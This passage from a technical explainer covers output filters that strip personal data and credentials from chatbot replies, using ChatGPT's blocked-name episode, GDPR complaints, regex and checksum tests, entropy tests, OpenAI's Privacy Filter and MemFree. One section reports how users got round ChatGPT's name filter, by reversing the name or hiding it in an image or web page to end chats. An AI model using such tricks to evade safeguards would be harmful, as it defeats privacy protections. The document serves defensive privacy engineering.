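Regenerating the text can avoid the gaps that masking leaves. For example, the model might write that a customer reported the fault and the support team asked for a call back. The extra run is worthwhile when a masked sentence would be useless, but neither Amazon's nor Microsoft's personal-data filter offers regeneration as an action, so the developer has to build it.

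AWS recommends masking most personal data and blocking replies that contain credentials such as passwords and private keys. Blocking is reasonable for credentials, even though it discards useful text, because with masking, a detector that finds only part of a long key leaves the rest visible, and a reply that contains one live key may contain others. AWS also warns against masking too much, because users who keep losing harmless text find ways around the filter. All these replacements work only if the software holds the text back until the check finishes.

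### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late 2024, a crude filter in ChatGPT attracted worldwide attention. It probably originated in April 2023, when Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's claim that he was among those found guilty in a bribery case. His lawyers said he had reported the bribes and was never charged, according to Fortune (2023). OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. By mid-2023, ChatGPT broke off its responses whenever Hood's name came up, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024).

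In November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT would start to answer the question "Who is David Mayer?", then delete what it had written and display "I'm unable to produce a response", according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn’t Say the Name ‘David Mayer’* (2024). 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reported that the names of two law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain, also ended the chat. Users soon found that the names of David Faber, a television news anchor, and Guido Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer, had the same effect.

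404 Media reported that asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also produced the error. The prompt did not contain the forbidden name, so the filter was probably checking the model's output. Ars Technica found that the names caused no trouble in OpenAI's interface for developers, which suggests that the block was part of the ChatGPT app, not the model.

OpenAI first said only that ChatGPT may sometimes withhold information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name", and by December 3 it had lifted the block on David Mayer. The other names still caused errors that week. A spokesman told The New York Times that the company did not comment on individual cases (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024).

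Some of the names have a plausible explanation. Turley complained in 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment claim against him, although he told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him. Scorza had written publicly about using European law to make OpenAI delete his data, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* suggests that OpenAI responded by blocking his name.

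Other blocked names remain unexplained. Zittrain said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him, and reporters found no reason for Faber's inclusion. Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI for defamation, was not on the list. No one established which David Mayer had caused the block. Internet users suspected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family, but he denied making any request, and ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild" normally.

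Techdirt accused Ars Technica of presenting speculation as knowledge. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars article, replied that the filter dated from the settlement with Hood and that OpenAI had never disputed his reporting. The connection to Hood is convincing because the block appeared soon after he threatened to sue. But OpenAI's silence is weak evidence about the other names, and Edwards had written only that the first block "possibly" appeared at the time of the settlement.

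The filter affected everyone who shared a blocked name. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who asks ChatGPT to sort a class list and gets an error because one pupil is called David Mayer. A theatre professor in Manchester called David Mayer had already been confused with a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list who had used his name as an alias. According to his family, the mix-up disrupted his travel, bank transactions and academic correspondence until he died in 2023, aged 94. OpenAI would not tell The New York Times whether his case was related to the block.

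The block could also cause trouble for people whose names weren't blocked. The engineer Riley Goodside showed that a faint "David Mayer" hidden in a picture of an equation could shut down a chat, and the user might never find out why. Anyone could have added a blocked name to a web page to stop ChatGPT from reading it aloud or summarising it.

OpenAI chose to match a name without checking which person the reply was about, and to end the whole chat when it found a match. Both choices made the harm worse. If it had masked the name instead, the teacher would have received a sorted list with one name missing. A narrower rule could have looked for Hood's name near the word "bribery". That would have allowed replies about other people with his name, but it would also have blocked the true statement that he exposed the bribery, so the rule would still need a classifier to judge what a sentence claims.

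### Erasure and correction under European law

Scorza's complaint relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate and gives people the right to have false data corrected and, in some cases, to have data deleted. A company normally has one month to respond, or three if the request is complex.

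A record is fairly easy to delete from a training set once someone has found it, but much harder to remove from a finished model, because training spreads its effect over a huge number of parameters. The CNIL considers retraining the most effective remedy, but accepts that its cost can be out of proportion to the harm. In one of its examples, a public figure who asks to be removed from a large language model that correctly describes public figures can, in principle, expect a refusal. In another, a person whose insurance settlement appears in a model's answers is entitled to a solution.

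If retraining is too expensive, the CNIL recommends filtering the output, either permanently or until the next version of the model. The company must show that the filter works and that users can't get around it. ChatGPT's name block might well have failed that test as a remedy for false statements, because it didn't cover OpenAI's developer API.

The CNIL also prefers general rules that detect and replace personal data over a blacklist of people who have complained. A blacklist can reveal who complained, since an outsider can try different names and see which ones change the output. ChatGPT users did almost exactly this and published a list of names within days. But a chatbot that replaced every name with a placeholder could not answer questions about a prime minister, and the CNIL recommends general rules only where producing personal data isn't the purpose. For a general chatbot, a carefully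 secured blacklist may be the only practical kind of filter.

The privacy organisation noyb argues that hiding data is not enough. One of its two complaints against OpenAI, filed in April 2024, concerns a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, only block it on certain prompts.

The second, more serious complaint dates from March 2025. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children and tried to kill a third. The story was false, but it included his home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT stopped repeating it after OpenAI let the system search the web for people. noyb objects that the false data may still be inside the model, and that the GDPR applies to data a company holds internally as well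 as data it shows. It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and to consider fining the company.

Both complaints are now with Ireland's data protection authority. The first was still pending in late 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, and noyb listed the second as pending in November 2026. So the most important regulator here has not yet decided whether blocking an output satisfies the law, and the CNIL's guidance does not bind the Irish authority.

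noyb's argument is strongest for memorised data. If a model has stored a real address, a filter leaves it there, and anyone who gets around the filter can retrieve it. The argument is weaker for invented claims. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, stresses that such statements are new content and not copies of incorrect training data. There may be no record of the Holmen story to delete, and retraining on cleaned data might not prevent a similar one. Jansen, who works on AI and privacy strategy at Volkswagen, also asks whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all, and suggests that it depends on whether the statement looks like fact or fiction. The story about Holmen looked like fact, so this distinction would do little to help OpenAI.

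A proposed change in EU law may make filtering an official fallback for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring developers to remove any such data they find in a model. If that would mean re-engineering the model, they would have to keep the data out of its outputs instead, according to the Commission's explanation, quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The member states agreed on their negotiating position for the wider package on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations on the final text could not start until the European Parliament had settled its own position, according to White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Even if the Commission's clause becomes law, it won't resolve either of noyb's complaints, because a date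 of birth is not sensitive data in this sense and the GDPR covers criminal convictions in a separate article.

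## Finding personal data and secrets in a reply

Once a developer has decided which data to remove, the filter has to find it. Detectors range from one-line search patterns to large language models. This invented reply gives each of them something to find:

> Maria Jensen paid for order 7305-2218-4466-9102 with card 4000 1234 5678 9017. Her temporary password is summer2026, and the API key is demo-7Q4X-91LM. If anything fails, call her at home on 555-0142.

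A perfect detector would mark the name, card number, password, key and phone number, but not the order number.

### Patterns and checksums

A regular expression is a pattern that describes the form of a piece of text, and searching for one takes almost no computing. The pattern `\d{3}-\d{4}` matches three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. It finds 555-0142, but it also matches twice inside the order number, so the reader would get "order 7{PHONE}-4{PHONE}". Adding `\b` at each end fixes this by making the match start and stop at the edge of a word.

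Patterns work best on rigid formats. Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested three detectors on 100 tidy invented examples and 560 messy ones, with problems such as missing punctuation, abbreviations or spelling mistakes. One of them, Presidio, an open-source toolkit originally developed by Microsoft, uses patterns for numbers and a trained model for names. It found every US Social Security number and every IP address in both sets. Phone numbers come in more formats, and Presidio found 80% of them in the tidy examples and 76% in the messy ones. It found 90% of card numbers in the tidy examples and 70% in the messy ones.

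The order number in the sample reply has sixteen digits in groups of four, like the card number, so a typical card pattern marks both. A checksum can separate them. The last digit of a card number is a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the others with the Luhn algorithm. To check a number, the software doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds the results to the remaining digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10.

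| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card number | 4 0 0 0 | 1 2 3 4 | 5 6 7 8 | 9 0 1 7 |
| After doubling | 8 0 0 0 | 2 2 6 4 | 1 6 5 8 | 9 0 2 7 |
| Sum | 8 | 14 | 20 | 18 |

The sums add up to 60, so the card number passes. The order number comes to 62 and fails.

One in ten random numbers passes the check-digit test for card numbers by chance, so a filter that uses the test would still wrongly redact about 100 of 1,000 sixteen-digit order numbers in a shop's replies. The test also rejects about nine in ten card numbers that a model has made up at random. It can't help find names, passwords or phone numbers, which have no check digit.

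Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, recommend applying checksums after detection, not as a condition for it. Their detector, built at Cisco, marks any number that the text presents as a card number, even if the checksum fails. A filter that required a valid checksum would let through a card number with one mistyped digit, exposing the fifteen correct digits. Presidio uses the checksum to set a confidence score. Its patterns return 0.85 or 1.0 depending on the result, according to *Hardening x402* (2026). The developers chose these scores as weights, so 0.85 doesn't mean that 85% of such matches are real.

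Pattern matching also doesn't take meaning into account. Microsoft's *Azure-Language-Text-PII-redaction* gives the example of a ten-digit number, which becomes identifiable as a phone number when "You can reach me at my office number" comes before it. Rule-based tools can look for such words near a match, which helps them recognise a phone number but not decide whether it is private. *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) notes that Presidio and Google's Cloud DLP treat every match to a known type of personal data as sensitive.

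### Randomness tests for keys

Many providers begin their API keys with a fixed prefix, which a pattern can find. A company that keeps a list of its own keys can also search for them exactly. For other keys, a filter can measure how random a string looks, using Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the string taken up by character i. In demo-7Q4X-91LM, the hyphen appears twice and twelve other characters appear once each. The entropy is therefore 12 × (1/14) × log₂ 14 + (2/14) × log₂ 7, or 3.66 bits per character.

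| String | What it is | Entropy | Flagged at 3.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| demo-7Q4X-91LM | API key | 3.66 | Yes |
| summer2026 | Password | 2.92 | No |
| please-call-me | Ordinary phrase | 2.84 | No |
| uncopyrightable | Ordinary word | 3.91 | Yes |

With a cut-off of 3.5, the test catches the key but misses the password. It also removes the word "uncopyrightable", which scores higher than the key because its fifteen letters are all different. Longer strings are easier to judge because English soon repeats its common letters. A filter can therefore skip anything shorter than about 20 characters, but it would then skip the sample key too.

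Entropy tests miss most passwords that people choose themselves, because memorable passwords tend not to look random. The tests' typical false alarm is a file hash, a long string that programmers use to check that a file hasn't changed. A hash looks as random as a key, and a coding assistant may have good reason to print one.

### Recognising names

No pattern can cover every name, so a filter can use named-entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text identifies the names of people, places and organisations. Presidio's default model for this comes from spaCy, an open-source language-processing library.

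In Zafar and Nowaczyk's test, Presidio found 97% of people's names in the tidy text and 95% in the messy text. For places, it found 73% and 46%. Many of the place names were computer-generated, such as "Salaston", so Presidio would probably find a larger share of real towns. About a quarter of what it marked was wrong, even in the tidy text. Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a mark as correct if it had the right type and overlapped the correct span, so marking half a name was a success even though a reader would still see the other half.

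Most recognisers have a fixed list of types. GLiNER, a family of open models, takes the names of the types as part of its input and finds spans that fit them, so a developer can add "employee number" without retraining the model. Pioneer's *GLiNER2-PII* describes a version trained to recognise 42 types of personal data. Most popular versions process the type names again with every text, which requires extra computation, and longer descriptions take longer to process.

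GLiNER models sometimes find an item but give it the wrong type. In Hsu and Berlin's tests, one version labelled a French driving licence number as an IP address, and another labelled an Indian tax number as a bank code. The mistake hardly matters if the filter masks every type in the same way, but if the developer has chosen to block tax numbers and only log bank codes, the mislabelled tax number gets through the filter.

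### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels a text

A token classifier labels every token in a text. OpenAI (2026) describes how it built one, Privacy Filter, in the model card published with the model in April. The company trained a small language model to predict the next token, then replaced its output layer with one that scores 33 labels. It also let each token draw on the text to its right as well as its left, up to 128 tokens each way in each layer. It then trained the model further on labelled examples to find personal data.

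Privacy Filter labels the whole text in a single forward pass (one run through its layers), while a chatbot asked to list the personal data would need a separate pass for every token of its answer. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for any one token, because each layer contains 128 small networks, called experts, and sends each token through four of them. This reduces computation but not memory use, since all the experts have to be loaded. Hsu and Berlin measured Privacy Filter's peak graphics memory at 6.25 GiB and its median processing time at 174 milliseconds per text, compared with 0.33 GiB and 20 milliseconds for their own detector.

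Six of the filter's eight categories cover only items that relate to a private person or, for URLs, a private audience. The exceptions are account numbers and secrets. The filter should therefore mark a home phone number but not a company's switchboard number. IP addresses count as URLs, and card numbers count as account numbers. Placeholder keys from a tutorial don't count as secrets.

Each of the eight categories has four labels that show where a token sits in a span: B for the beginning, I for the inside, E for the end, and S for a single-token span. Tokens outside any span get the label O, so there are 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 labels in total.

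### From token labels to whole spans

Giving each token its most probable label can break up a span. Suppose the phone number consists of four tokens, and the model returns these invented probabilities. The table shows only O and the four phone labels to save space.

| Token | O | B | I | E | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 555 | 0.10 | **0.80** | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| - | 0.15 | 0.02 | **0.75** | 0.05 | 0.03 |
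| 01 | **0.50** | 0.03 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 42 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.10 | **0.70** | 0.05 |

Choosing the best label for each token separately gives B, I, O, E (beginning, inside, outside, end). This is not a valid span, because the O interrupts it before the E. A program that masked every token not labelled O would send the reader {PHONE}01{PHONE}, leaving two digits of the number visible.

Privacy Filter uses constrained Viterbi decoding, which chooses the best complete sequence of labels from the valid ones. In a valid sequence, the label after B or I must be I or E of the same category, and the label after O, E or S must be O or start a new span.

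The decoder moves through the text one token at a time and keeps only the best valid sequence ending in each label. After "555", the leading sequence is B, with 0.80. After the hyphen, it is B, I, with 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. At "01", the sequence can't continue with O, so it continues with I, for 0.60 × 0.42 = 0.252. At "42", it ends with E, for 0.252 × 0.70 = 0.176. The best valid alternative marks only "555-01" and scores 0.003. The decoder therefore chooses B, I, I, E, and the filter masks the whole number. The broken sequence would have scored higher, at 0.21, but the rules exclude it.

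With 33 labels, four tokens have 33⁴ possible label sequences, or about 1.2 million. The decoder needs at most 33 × 33 = 1,089 comparisons for each new token, so it doesn't have to check every sequence.

Developers who run the model on someone else's server may have to turn its token scores into spans themselves. For example, Triton AI, a service at the University of California, San Diego, returns the 33 scores for each token without converting them into spans.

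### Trading precision for recall

The decoder adds up logarithms of probabilities, which gives the same winner as multiplying the probabilities. The full score of a sequence of labels y is

score(y) = Σ [log p(yₜ) + b(yₜ₋₁, yₜ)]

where p(yₜ) is the model's probability for the label of token t, and b depends on the step from the previous label. For a forbidden step, b is minus infinity. For the others, developers can set six values, called transition biases, which make the decoder more or less willing to stay outside a span, start one, continue it, close it, or begin another straight afterwards. A positive value encourages a step and a negative one discourages it, according to Software Mansion's *Interface*, the manual for a library that can run the filter. With all six at zero, the decoder only enforces the rules about valid spans.

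Suppose a reply contains a four-token phone number and the model is unsure about it. The label sequence that leaves the number unmarked scores −2.0 and the one that marks it scores −3.2, so the filter doesn't mask the number. From the word before the number to the word after it, the unmarked sequence takes five steps from O to O, while the marked one takes none. If the developer sets the bias for staying in O to −0.3, the unmarked sequence's score drops by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 to −3.5, and the filter masks the number.

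But the bias applies to the whole text, so an order number with the same scores would also be redacted. Recall rises and precision falls. The biases add no information about which number is private, so they are a poor remedy for a filter that can't interpret a company's documents.

Steele (2026), in *Benchmarking OpenAI's Privacy Filter*, tried 30 settings of the filter on four short examples where it had missed most of the personal data. With the most aggressive settings, the filter found 14 of the 15 items, but it also made five times as many marks and masked words such as "our" and "please" as names.

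### OpenAI's own results

OpenAI summarises most results as F1, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

| Test | Precision | Recall | F1 by token | F1 by exact span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PII-Masking-300k | 0.940 | 0.980 | 0.960 | 0.926 |
| PII-Masking-300k, corrected labels | 0.968 | 0.981 | 0.974 | 0.942 |
| CredData (credentials in code) | 0.747 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.617 |

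PII-Masking-300k is a large collection of invented texts in six languages. In CredData, which contains program code, the filter marked nearly all the tokens that belong to real credentials, but a quarter of the tokens it marked were not part of one. The span score is much lower because the filter often marks the wrong start or end of a credential. These errors support AWS's advice to block replies containing credentials instead of masking them.

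The corrected figures come from a review of the benchmark's labels. OpenAI first used rules to remove labels that were clearly wrong, such as those on placeholder values. Both sets of results for PII-Masking-300k include this step. OpenAI then had a larger model, GPT-5.4, read each span that the filter had marked but the benchmark had not, and decide from context whether a label was missing. It found about 10,000 missing labels, and OpenAI excluded those spans from the filter's errors. Human reviewers checked 100 of the decisions and agreed with all of them.

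OpenAI also asked the larger model about spans that the benchmark had labelled but the filter had not marked. The model agreed with human reviewers only 85% of the time on these spans, so OpenAI kept the labels. This was the cautious choice, because removing them would have left some of the filter's real misses out of the count.

The correction can still only raise the filter's scores. The review covered places where the filter had marked something, so it could turn false alarms into successes, and precision rose from 0.940 to 0.968 while recall barely changed. A name that both the benchmark and the filter had missed was never reviewed, although finding it would have lowered recall. The reviewing model is also from the same GPT-5 family that OpenAI used to label some of the filter's training data, so the two may make the same mistakes. The sample of 100 is less of a problem, because if more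 than 3% of the decisions had been wrong, the reviewers would probably have found at least one error.

OpenAI's stress tests show how much the filter depends on the surrounding words. In one set of about 1,200 short English examples, a clue came just before the item, such as "This is my home landline number" before a phone number. In a similar set, the clue came after the item, and another set had no clue.

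| Category | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Secret | 0.708 | 0.416 | 0.361 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |
| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| All eight categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |

The model can recognize an email address by its form, but for phone numbers and dates it depends heavily on a clue in the surrounding text. The clue's position matters surprisingly much, given that the model can use text on both sides, possibly because the model learned only from text to the left in its first phase of training. A clue that follows the number causes another problem when a filter works on a streamed reply, because the user may see the number before the language model has generated the clue.

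The sample reply is fairly easy by this measure, because "password is" and "at home on" come right before the items. Real replies often contain fewer such cues. For example, a model asked for the administrator's phone number may answer with only the digits.

Recall also dropped as the distance grew between a piece of personal data and the clue that identifies it. In the examples OpenAI wrote, the user introduces "marigold" as a code word for an account number and gives the number much later. OpenAI suspects that the training data contained too few such cases. The model's design also limits the distance, because each of its eight layers can pass information along by at most 128 tokens. A clue more than 1,024 tokens away therefore can't affect the label, even though the filter accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

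The filter is weaker in many languages other than English. On PII-Masking-300k, F1 varies little, from 0.914 for Dutch to 0.934 for English. On another set of invented texts, the filter scored 0.933 for Portuguese, 0.878 for Arabic, 0.850 for Western Punjabi and 0.758 for Hausa. When the clue came before the item, recall was between 0.715 and 0.821 in eleven other languages, against 0.956 in English. However, the English figure is 0.863 in the model card's table of clues, apparently for the same 1,181 examples, so the real gap may be smaller. The model card doesn't explain the difference.

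Unusual formatting also causes failures. Recall ranged from 0.63 to 0.98 depending on the kind of formatting. For one kind, precision fell to 0.27 because the filter mislabeled fragments of other data as names. Output filters encounter unusual formatting less often than input filters because models usually write phone numbers in a standard format, though a user can ask for a different one.

Fine-tuning on 1% of the training data raised F1 from 0.545 to 0.879 on SPY, a collection of invented medical and legal questions. Using 10% raised it to 0.962. SPY counts only information about the person asking the question, so marking anyone else's name counts as a false alarm. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning this rule rather than from getting better at recognising names. Fine-tuning is still useful to a company with its own rule, because the filter can't apply a new rule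 without further training.

In August 2026, OpenAI's researchers published a new version of the card, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026), with the same figures. They warn against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity and recommend human review for medical, legal and financial text.

### Asking a language model

A general language model can take a policy written in plain English, such as "mark home addresses but not office addresses". It returns a list of the items it finds, and ordinary software then searches for them in the reply. If the model changes a single character of a key while copying it, the software won't find that key.

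Zafar and Nowaczyk gave this task to Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. It had the best F1 of their three detectors, 0.921 on the tidy text and 0.848 on the messy text, although each detector was tested only on the types it supports. But it missed 22% of the names in the messy text, and 14 of its 560 answers were too badly formed for the software to read. A filter has to treat such an answer as a failed check, or the reply will go out unfiltered. The model also mislabeled many card numbers as Social Security numbers. The researchers counted these as misses, but a filter that masks both types would still have masked those card numbers.

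Larger models can use knowledge of the subject to distinguish personal data from text that resembles it. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested six commercial models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, on chats between tutors and pupils, where numbers in the exercises can look like personal data. Presidio scored an F1 of 0.379. A prompt that explained the mathematical setting scored 0.802, and one that also used information about which parts of the chat were math-heavy scored 0.821. Large models add cost and delay, which make them hard to justify for every reply from a busy chatbot.

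### Independent comparisons

In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) compared Privacy Filter with GPT-4o (an older OpenAI model), Presidio, and a 2024 version of GLiNER, without training any of them on the test data. A span counted as correct only if it started and ended in exactly the right place.

| Test (F1) | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (general) | **0.855** | 0.431 | 0.577 | 0.543 |
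| Nemotron (general) | **0.559** | 0.438 | 0.538 | 0.478 |
| Kiji (customer support) | **0.596** | 0.430 | 0.349 | 0.420 |
| Gretel (finance) | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.502 | **0.576** |
| SPY (medical) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.498 | **0.702** |
| SPY (legal) | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.502 | **0.587** |

Privacy Filter beat Presidio on all of these tests, but outside AI4Privacy its scores are far below the 0.926 that OpenAI reports for exact spans. In most of those tests, it found much of the personal data but also marked too much other text. On the medical questions, for example, recall was 0.818 and precision was 0.324. SPY's narrow definition of personal data explains part of the low precision.

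Steele found almost the opposite on more than 500 real documents. Precision was between 0.77 and 0.85, but recall was only 0.38 on health records and 0.10 on web pages. Steele works for Tonic.ai, which sells a competing product that scored between 0.92 and 0.99 on the same documents.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as personal data. Two of the misses Steele cites, an office address with a fax number and a company's email address for orders, aren't private under OpenAI's definitions, and a help desk would want to keep them. A card described as "Visa ending in 4427" is a more convincing miss. The definitions also don't easily explain the result on health records, which are mostly about private patients. John Snow Labs, which sells software for medical text, reports a similar gap on clinical documents, with an F1 of 0.55 for Privacy Filter and 0.95 for its own product. Both companies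 have an interest in the result, but a hospital should still test the filter on its own records before relying on it.

Hsu and Berlin made the fairest comparison at a realistic rate of false alarms. They set each detector's cut-off so that, for each type of data, it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. Real leaks are rare, so false alarms can outnumber them even at a low rate. The researchers could compare Privacy Filter only on email addresses and phone numbers. It found at least 98.6% of the email addresses in both of their benchmarks, but 94.8% of the phone numbers in one and 86.6% in the other. Their own, much smaller model found 90.4% and 99.5% of the phone numbers. Neither model found more phone numbers in both benchmarks, even though the researchers had used the same rules to label the test data and to train their own model.

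The researchers also found that labels in the AI4Privacy benchmark were often doubtful. For example, it labels the code in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. When the researchers relabelled the data to require some evidence in the text, between 59% and 86% of the examples in five categories lost their label. For the same output, their model's recall for Social Security numbers was 24% with the old labels and 92% with the new ones. The new labels are also uncertain, since two other language models agreed with them in only about 70% of a sample of disputed cases. Differences between two products' published F1 scores may therefore mostly reflect differences in the labels used to test them.

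Besides accuracy, products differ in where they process the text. Cloud services such as Amazon's and Google's require the developer to send the unredacted text to another company (*SurrogateShield*, 2026), while Presidio and Privacy Filter can run on the developer's own machines.

### Using several detectors together

Because the detectors fail in different ways, Zafar and Nowaczyk recommend combining them. Suppose a pattern finds 80% of phone numbers and a token classifier finds 90%. If their misses are independent, together they find 1 − 0.2 × 0.1, or 98%. In practice the figure will be lower, because both are likely to miss a number in a strange format. False alarms also add up, so it makes sense to use each detector only for the types of data it handles well, such as patterns for keys with known prefixes and a trained model for names.

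When two detectors mark overlapping spans, the software should mask everything either one marked. If a classifier marks "555-01" and a pattern marks "555-0142", masking only the span with the higher confidence score could leave the last two digits visible.

A filter can also improve recall by giving the detector the user's question along with the reply. Microsoft's example is a conversation about renewing a passport, in which the customer writes "It's 123456789, thanks." Microsoft's service does not recognise the number from that line alone, but does when the earlier lines are included. A chatbot's reply to "What is Maria's passport number?" may be just as short, so the detector should receive both the question and the reply, and the software should then mask only the spans within the reply.

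## Comparing replies with the training data

Patterns, name recognisers and token classifiers detect text that resembles personal data. A filter can instead check whether a reply contains text from the model's training data. This check needs no rules about formats, so it can catch a copied medical note that contains no name or number. It will also flag text that many models have memorised but that doesn't need redacting, such as the national anthem.

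### Rejecting a reply or blocking a token

The simplest filter waits for the finished reply, looks it up in the training data and runs the model again if there is a match. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, call this retroactive censoring. It works badly when the model is very likely to repeat a memorised text. If the model writes the same memorised sentence 95% of the time, it needs 20 runs on average to produce anything else. A filter that looks up only the whole reply also misses replies that start with copied text and then continue differently.

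The researchers therefore built MemFree, which checks each token during generation:

1. The model proposes its next token.
2. The software joins this token to the nine before it and looks up the ten-token sequence.
3. If the sequence is in the training data, the software sets the token's probability to zero and tries another. Otherwise it keeps the token and moves on.

The software only has to look up the sequence ending in the new token, because it has already checked the earlier ones. The model doesn't have to start again after a match.

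Suppose a model has memorised "For urgent database problems, call the administrator at home on 555-0142". Each word is one token, the comma is another, and the phone number is four.

| Token | Model's first choice | Ten-token sequence in the training data? | What the software keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | at | Too short to check | at |
| 10 | home | Yes | night |
| 11 | on | No | on |
| 12–15 | 555-0142 | No | 555-0142 |

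The sentence is no longer an exact copy, but the reader still gets the real phone number. Once the software has replaced "home" with "night", the next nine tokens can't cause a match, because every ten-token sequence they complete contains the new word. Which token gets replaced depends on where the model happens to start copying. If it had started two words later, at "database", the tenth copied token would have been the first part of the phone number, and the software would have changed it.

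The MemFree filter prevents almost all exact copying. Ippolito and colleagues tested it on GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. The largest model, with six billion parameters, reproduced more than 12,000 test passages word for word without the filter and four with it. Most 50-token replies needed fewer than five changes.

### How a Bloom filter works

Searching hundreds of gigabytes of text for every new token would be too slow, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that records which items belong to a set without storing the items themselves.

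The table is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. To add a sequence, the software runs it through several hash functions, each of which turns the text into a position in the row. The same text always gives the same positions, while a slightly different text gives unrelated ones. If a sequence gives positions 3, 8 and 14, the software sets those three bits to 1.

To look up a sequence, the software recalculates its positions and checks the bits there. If any of them is 0, the sequence is not in the set, because adding it would have set that bit to 1. A Bloom filter therefore has no false negatives. If all the bits are 1, the sequence is probably in the set, but it may be a false positive, because other sequences can set the same bits by chance.

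A Bloom filter uses its memory best when about half the bits are 1. With k hash functions, a sequence that isn't in the set then has a chance of (1/2)ᵏ of finding only 1s. A false positive rate of 1% requires a k of about 6.6, and Ippolito and colleagues used seven hash functions. The number of bits needed per item depends only on the false positive rate p:

bits per item = −ln(p) / (ln 2)²

For p = 0.01, this is 4.605 / 0.480, or about 9.6 bits per sequence. One billion ten-token sequences need 9.6 billion bits, or about 1.2 gigabytes. Storing the same sequences as lists of token numbers, at two bytes per token, would take 20 gigabytes.

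For the 800-gigabyte Pile, the researchers' filter took 1.6 gigabytes because it held only repeated sequences, which models are more likely to memorise. Storing every sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. At a 1% false positive rate, these sizes correspond to about 1.3 billion and 34 billion sequences. The smaller filter can miss rarer passages. The tests used only sequences that occurred at least ten times, and the four passages that got through were rarer than that. Newer training sets are much larger than the Pile, and ten trillion different sequences would need about 12 terabytes.

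A 1% false positive rate suits MemFree, where a false match rules out only one word choice. The rate would be too high for a filter that rejected the whole reply after any match, because a 300-token reply would have a 95% chance of at least one false match (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Reducing the rate to one in a million lowers that chance to 0.03% but takes three times as much memory, about 29 bits per item.

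One processor core made 10,000 lookups in 49.8 milliseconds. A 50-token reply needed about 42 lookups on average, which take roughly 0.2 milliseconds.

### Choosing the length of the sequence

A filter that matches short sequences blocks common phrases, while one that matches only long sequences lets short copied passages through. Ippolito and colleagues chose a length of ten tokens by judgement after looking at examples. To estimate the harm to ordinary answers, they counted how often the filter would have blocked part of the correct answer in standard language tests.

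| Test | Correct answers with a blocked sequence | Share of all ten-token sequences blocked |
|---|---|---|
| English news summaries (XSum) | 18.5% | 1.6% |
| German news summaries (MLSum) | 58.7% | 2.6% |
| Summaries of US bills (BillSum) | 88.6% | 3.0% |
| Russian descriptions (WebNLG) | 99.6% | 42.9% |

The last column is the better guide because a long answer is likely to contain a false positive. About 1% of sequences match by chance, so most of the blocks on English news are false positives. Summaries of bills do worse because they repeat the long names of laws. The Russian result comes from GPT-Neo's vocabulary, which is based on English and breaks Russian words into many tokens, so ten tokens may be only a few words. A developer can reduce the damage by leaving out sources safe to quote, such as legislation, or by using longer sequences.

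Even a filter that matches sequences of only ten tokens often misses personal data. A four-token phone number causes a match only if the model also copies at least six tokens around it. If the model puts a memorised number into a new sentence, MemFree doesn't block it. Matching four-token sequences would catch the number, but it would also block phrases like "at the end of".

### GitHub Copilot's filter for public code

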